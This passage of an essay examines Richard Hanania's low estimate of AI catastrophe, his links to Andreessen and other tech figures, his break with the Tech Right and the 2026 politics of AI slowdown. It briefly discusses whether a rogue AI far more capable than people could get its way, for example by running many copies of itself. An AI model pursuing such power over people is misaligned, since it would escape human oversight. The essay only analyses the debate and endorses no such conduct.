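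Its supporters disagree about the danger. One commenter on the forum thread *What is up with e/acc* says most of them are apolitical and see a ban on AI much as others would see a ban on penicillin. By this account, they think a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, or at least that AI will save far more lives than it takes. Another commenter replies that many, apparently including Jezos, are more interested in AI as the next stage of evolution after humanity. People who hold that view could accept the replacement of human beings rather than see it as a catastrophe. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends Jezos against the charge that he is relaxed about extinction, and says the real disagreement is over whether markets will align AI by themselves.

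| | Hanania | Andreessen | e/acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | Low, but high enough to work on (4 per cent for a doom people could avert) | Fears are misplaced | No agreed view: negligible, outweighed by the benefits, or not clearly a catastrophe |
| Technical safety work | Applauds it | Suspects that professional safety experts are paid to be alarmed | Founders think safety is the wrong way to frame the issue; supporters trust markets |
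| Government regulation | Opposes government control of the industry | Wants open markets to decide | Opposes anything that slows development |

All three oppose regulation, but their views of the danger and their reasons differ. Only Hanania gives a specific chance that the doomers are right and encourages their technical research. People who share these politics seem to agree more on policy than on the size of the risk. But three cases are few, and someone who already dislikes regulation has a motive to settle on a low estimate, whatever the argument for it.

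### Ties to technology figures and firms

Hanania wrote in 2023 that he had "no connections to the industry", though in the same essay he said he had got to know some of its entrepreneurs. One he knew was Andreessen, who had been a guest on his podcast in August 2021. In May 2022, Smith reports, Andreessen asked him to "make me a chat of smart right-wing people". Hanania gathered eight or ten, including elite law students, federal court clerks, the entrepreneur Erik Torenberg and Katherine Boyle, an investor at Andreessen's firm. He later added the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. Andreessen liked to rename the group, and one of its names was "Journalism Deniers and Richard". Hanania left in June 2023, after arguing with the others about Trump's claims of election fraud.

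He had other admirers in the industry. Thiel and Sacks endorsed *The Origins of Woke*, and Musk has praised his writing. *Right-Wing Writer Richard Hanania's Racist Past Exposed*, HuffPost's article on his early work, named Andreessen and the chief executive of Substack among those who had championed him.

These people admired him for his attacks on diversity policy. The messages in the chat have disappeared, and nothing Hanania has said about it concerns AI. He credits Pinker and Hanson with influencing his views on AI, and neither is a technology investor.

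Hanania doesn't appear to have debated or interviewed the founders of e/acc, though a Twitter exchange would be easy to miss. His links to them are indirect. Torenberg, from the chat, hosted them on Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* in March 2023, and Lonsdale, one of Hanania's examples of the Tech Right, interviewed Verdon.

Hanania later had a more direct financial interest, when Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating labour, reportedly sponsored a post in his newsletter in July 2026. According to Fortune, the company wants "the full automation of the economy" and measures its potential market by the wages of everyone on Earth, about $60 trillion a year. The sponsorship gives readers reason to be more careful with what he writes about automation after that date, but it can't explain his doubts about AI doom, which he had published at least a year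 earlier.

His views on jobs also suit Mechanize, regardless of any payment. In *Destroying Jobs Is the Entire Basis of Progress*, Hanania points out that India has about four times as many people as the United States and about four times as many jobs. He argues that the number of jobs follows the number of people, so jobs can't be what makes a country rich, and politicians shouldn't block self-driving cars or automated ports to protect them. That is a good reply to the fear that one invention will cause permanent unemployment, but a weaker reply to worries about Mechanize. In the past, people who lost their work to a machine could move to work that machines couldn't do, but full automation would leave no such work.

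## Why he turned against the Tech Right

In his 2023 essay, Hanania predicted that newcomers from technology would make conservatism better informed, friendlier to markets and less populist. By populism he means politics that rejects experts and established institutions in favour of the instincts of ordinary supporters. In his view, the right had a "human capital problem" that left it open to conspiracy theories and fake news, and self-made entrepreneurs with scientific backgrounds could only help. Hanania recalls in *Why the Tech Right Failed* that a major Silicon Valley figure told him a former congressional leader had shared the essay in a group chat of prominent tech entrepreneurs and urged them to help fix the Republican Party.

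In the 2023 essay, Hanania also wrote that the Tech Right was "becoming more tribal", and that its members exaggerated their differences with the left and made excuses for the right. He took this as a sign that the alliance would last. But his prediction depended on the newcomers correcting the right, and people who make excuses for their allies are unlikely to correct them.

### From first doubts to *Kakistocracy*

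Hanania's doubts were public by 28 October 2024, eight days before the presidential election. In an essay that day, he complained that billionaires had started to think like Catturd, the popular pro-Trump Twitter account named in its title. He admitted he had not anticipated that "being in right-wing circles makes even the smartest people dumber". Trump's business backers kept falling for fake news, and anyone could watch them change online. Hanania concluded that "no individual is that smart" and that everybody relies on their surroundings for an accurate picture of the world.

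He voted for Trump anyway. In 2025 he told Saul, in *My interview with a Trump voter who regrets his choice*, that his endorsement had conceded nearly everything liberals said about Trump's corruption and lying. He had still expected ordinary Republican policies, because the first term had mostly delivered them. Instead, Trump imposed tariffs at rates Hanania says nobody had thought possible. Trump also made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, health secretary, though Hanania had explicitly predicted he would not. Hanania blames himself for giving the first term too much weight and neglecting his own argument that the movement was becoming a cult of personality.

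This regret is mostly about Trump, who chose the tariffs and Kennedy. Hanania was separately disappointed with the technologists, and in 2025 mainly with Elon Musk, who was then running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body. In an article for the magazine UnHerd, Hanania called the Tech Right's effect on policy "a mixed bag". He had got some of what he wanted from the administration, and around the same time he gave an interview about his part in helping it end diversity programmes. But he was disgusted by the stream of falsehoods that Musk sent to some 219 million followers. He thought Musk more reckless than the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones, who usually starts from a real document. His explanation was that the traits that make someone successful in business don't necessarily carry over to politics.

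Noah Smith (2025) had reached a similar verdict on the movement's politics in *The Tech Right is not succeeding*, writing after DOGE that technologists had once again proved "ham-handed" in politics. Hanania's own judgement of DOGE hardened, and by July 2026 he found it "horrifying" as someone who wants a smaller government. He says Musk consulted none of the scholars in Washington who have spent years working out how to shrink the state. In Hanania's view, the cuts left the government less capable without meaningfully reducing spending.

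That month he also published *Kakistocracy*, whose title is Greek for rule by the worst people. He argues in it that populism fails for structural reasons, according to the page for *Terms of Engagement*, a podcast from Harvard's Ash Center on which he discussed the book. The page also quotes him as saying he was horrified at what he "had helped create".

Reviewers Hanania admires mostly accepted the book's thesis. Robin Hanson, who had influenced his views on AI, agreed in *Hanania on Populism*, on Overcoming Bias, that factions whose supporters are less elite tend to govern less well, all else equal. But Hanson said a few pages of argument and data would have persuaded him, and that many other "all else equal" rules are just as plausible. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog found big sections of the book "almost trivial", since recent American politics had already provided the evidence, but praised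 it for explaining why and when populism brings bad leaders to power. The economist Scott Sumner called it the definitive account of populism in this century.

Sumner also thought the book wasn't anti-populist enough. In *Populism the empirical evidence*, Hanania agreed that democratic institutions gather information better in the long run, but he brought up Peru, which he thinks has done well since the presidency of Alberto Fujimori, a populist the country later imprisoned. So he treats the failure of populism as a strong tendency with exceptions.

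### Why intelligence didn't protect them

*Kakistocracy* is largely about what happens when badly informed people gain power. Hanania says he was more upset by what right-wing politics had done to the minds of smart people he knew, and he wrote about them in the Boston Globe article that he republished as *Why the Tech Right Failed*.

Hanania argues that intelligence doesn't protect people from false beliefs. It matters for specific tasks, but clever people can also use it to defend whatever they already want to think. Many in the Tech Right felt sure that the 2020 election had not been honest, and they were just as distrustful of what scientists had concluded about mRNA covid vaccines. Hanania found it hard to change their minds, even when they still trusted him.

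He then argues that reasonable opinions on politics and society depend on belonging to a "knowledge-producing ecosystem". Someone who wonders whether a vaccine is safe can't run a trial on thousands of people, so he has to rely on researchers who did, other researchers who looked for mistakes, and reporters who would gain from exposing a fraud. Hanania thinks people who reject both academics and journalists will stay ignorant, though he doesn't think everyone has to become one. His example is Marc Andreessen, who said in 2026 that he gets all his information from old books, podcasts, AI models and X, a list that includes no newspapers.

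The last premise is that people who reject these institutions adopt their allies' errors instead of thinking for themselves. When hostility to vaccines spread on the right in 2021, Hanania expected smarter conservatives to tolerate it for the sake of the coalition, but some embraced it. He thinks smart people would never have come up with this belief, or with the denial of the 2020 election result, on their own, and that they got the first from the movement's least informed supporters and the second from Trump. If smart people pick up beliefs this way, adding more of them to a movement won't make it better informed.

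The argument fits what happened to the people Hanania describes, but his evidence is mostly what he saw in their posts and group chats, and these people had chosen to join the right. The New York Review of Books pointed out in 2024 that Joe Biden had won more than 72 per cent of the 2020 vote in Santa Clara County, roughly Silicon Valley, and that Trump's supporters were still a minority of the tech elite. Hanania could say that the majority stayed sensible because they kept reading newspapers, but the people who joined the right may already have been the most drawn to conspiracy theories. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the converts believed before they moved right, and Hanania offers only his impression that they got worse.

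Covid is also a problem for his argument, because by his own account Silicon Valley was right to worry about the virus early and respectable opinion was wrong. Hanania now says that he shared some of the Tech Right's complaints about experts but never thought podcasts or Trump's movement more trustworthy on most issues, and that this balance turned out to be rare. But people have to use their own judgement to decide when the experts are wrong, and Hanania argues that individual judgement is weak. He recommends contempt for the populist way of acquiring knowledge and asks institutions to become more open to criticism, but neither would have helped anyone decide whom to believe in February 2020.

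His suggestion that the newcomers may have made the right even dumber is harder to support than his claim that they failed to improve it. By his own account, hostility to vaccines was spreading on the right two years before he named the Tech Right. The best evidence that the newcomers did harm comes from X, where Musk began paying popular accounts and, according to Hanania, had the algorithm show posts with links to far fewer people. Both changes favour striking claims over links to sources. In 2023 Hanania had treated Musk's purchase of the site as proof that conservatives were better off hoping for a few friendly rich men than courting intellectuals.

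### Rival explanations

Other writers think Hanania's explanation leaves out money, or that he misjudged the technologists from the start. Explanations of Silicon Valley's move right mainly focus on material incentives or the beliefs of the industry's leaders, according to Compact's *The Nerd Reich*.

It is easy to argue that material incentives drew tech moguls to Trump. The 2024 Republican platform promised to end the Democrats' "Crypto crackdown" and then turned to AI, and The New York Review of Books said this was enough to explain their support. Mike Masnick argues in a June 2026 post on his and Bode's site that the motive was access and power. He cites a July 2024 podcast in which Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz explained their support for Trump. They complained about Biden's policies on AI, crypto and antitrust, but they also seemed offended that Biden wouldn't meet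 them and that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission had ignored at least half a dozen requests.

Business interest explains the Tech Right's votes and donations better than its beliefs. A crypto investor has a financial reason to want a friendly regulator but none to doubt a vaccine. Programmable Mutter's *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right* argues that the industry's business model also shaped its thinking. That could well explain what founders believe about regulation or the press, but not what they believe about the 2020 election.

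Hanania expected entrepreneurs to make the party more pro-market. Self-interest explains the failure of this part of his prediction better than his own theory does, because an industry with friends in government can ask for favours instead of free markets. He now accuses the crypto industry of "taking regulatory capture to new heights". He might have foreseen this, since he had written a book on public choice theory.

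Another possibility is that the Tech Right and Trump's movement agreed on more from the start than Hanania noticed. The Argument distinguishes technologists such as Andreessen and Horowitz, who wanted deregulation and made an alliance of convenience, from others for whom populism is "the whole point". It puts Peter Thiel, with his sincere hostility to the establishment, in the second group. Even Andreessen may already have shared some of Trump's views. The Bulwark's *Why Tech Titans Love Trump and Hate ‘Introspection’* observes that parts of Trump's second inaugural address would have fit in Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

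The technologists were already hostile to universities and the press when they joined their populist allies, which is a serious objection to the claim that they picked up populism from those allies. Hanania's theory could still explain how they came to share their allies' false beliefs, since a person can despise universities without believing that an election was stolen. But Hanania had encouraged the hostility himself. In the 2023 essay he wrote that journalists and academics had "lost their minds" over race and sexuality, and he now admits that he once found this oppositional attitude justifiable.

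Andreessen told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that Democrats were to blame for Big Tech's turn against them. Krugman disputes this in *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats*, pointing to surveys of public trust. In 2011 Americans were three times as likely to rate technology companies more trustworthy than average as to rate them less trustworthy. Later research found that confidence in these companies had fallen further than confidence in any other type of institution. If so, Democrats who got tougher on the industry were acting in line with public opinion. Hanania accepts a version of Andreessen's complaint, writing that the "censoriousness and ideological extremism" of established institutions fuelled a backlash. That explains why people left the Democrats, but not why they also gave up newspapers.

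A reader who replied to Hanania's article proposed Joe Lonsdale as a partial counterexample. Lonsdale founded the Cicero Institute, which works on state-level policy, and helped start the University of Austin. The reader conceded that Lonsdale's posts are often not much better than Musk's, but argued that founders have to consult better sources to build a think tank or a university, or at least delegate to people who do. This example counts against Hanania's more pessimistic remarks about talented outsiders, but it also supports his main point, because Lonsdale does better when he works through an institution.

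### What changed for AI

The Tech Right may have adopted its allies' beliefs and still got much of what it wanted from government. Ehrett's argument that Big Tech steers Trump's coalition is consistent with this, as is the dispute over state AI laws. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that Republicans are openly split over a proposal to bar states from regulating AI, and that its opponents include the populist Marjorie Taylor Greene.

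Nothing in the 2026 article shows that Hanania's break with the movement led him to oppose its AI policy. He attacks Andreessen Horowitz for spending "unprecedented sums" on the midterm elections, but his objection is that the firm's money props up Trumpism when it is weak. AI policy was a large part of that year's campaign spending, and Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported in June that super PACs focused on AI had already spent $43.3 million on congressional races. Hanania doesn't criticise the AI rules that the firm wants, and his charge of regulatory capture is against crypto, so a reader could agree with the whole article and still want no new AI regulation.

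Hanania's remark that none of us is very smart alone resembles the first argument on his list against AI doom, that returns to intelligence diminish steeply. He doesn't connect them in the article, and the connection would be weak. The remark compares the accuracy of clever people's political opinions with that of other people's, while the argument about AI concerns whether a machine far more capable than any person could get its way. Hanania still thinks intelligence matters for specific tasks, and hacking is one. A machine might also overcome the limits of thinking alone by running thousands of copies that check one another's work. And the Tech Right's false beliefs did not stop it from gaining power. By Hanania's account, Musk was badly misinformed about politics when he took charge of cutting the federal government.

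The UnHerd article is closer to another item on the list, the claim that "intelligence" is a set of separate abilities. Hanania describes Musk as brilliant at building companies and hopeless at judging the news. But one man's uneven talents are weak evidence about machines, and Hanania doesn't use them that way.

The 2026 debate over AI has divided the coalition he described. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, want to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal safeguards are in place. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also wants restraint and rails against "AI oligarchs". Activists with ties to the Tea Party, an earlier right-wing populist movement, are protesting against data centres while the White House accuses Democrats of stifling innovation,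 according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). The technologists disagree too. Foster (2026), in *AI leaders call for a slowdown*, covers the September essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace. Musk backed the call for a slowdown, but David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the legislation Amodei proposed in November as "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Libertarians object to the Sanders bill for a different reason. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw.

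Hanania's position on the slowdown, the ban and data centres is unclear, and it can't be inferred from his anti-populism. Opposing populism would give him a reason to distrust a campaign led by Bannon and Sanders. But Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, also wants a slowdown, and an adviser to the populist president Hanania regrets voting for opposes Amodei's plan.

The July post was sponsored by Mechanize. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by the company's founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), answers critics who say that its work will destroy the world. Hanania asked readers who applied for jobs at Mechanize to use his links so that he would get credit. The post itself, however, contains no argument about AI risk.

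His new view of knowledge bears more directly on AI doom than his view of populists does. He got his 12 per cent by making up eight probabilities and multiplying them, a method far removed from a knowledge-producing ecosystem. If he applied his 2026 standard to that estimate, he would give less weight to his own numbers and more to what people who study AI have found by checking one another's work. Those people disagree widely about the danger, so he would have reason to be less confident in the figure, but not to raise or lower it.
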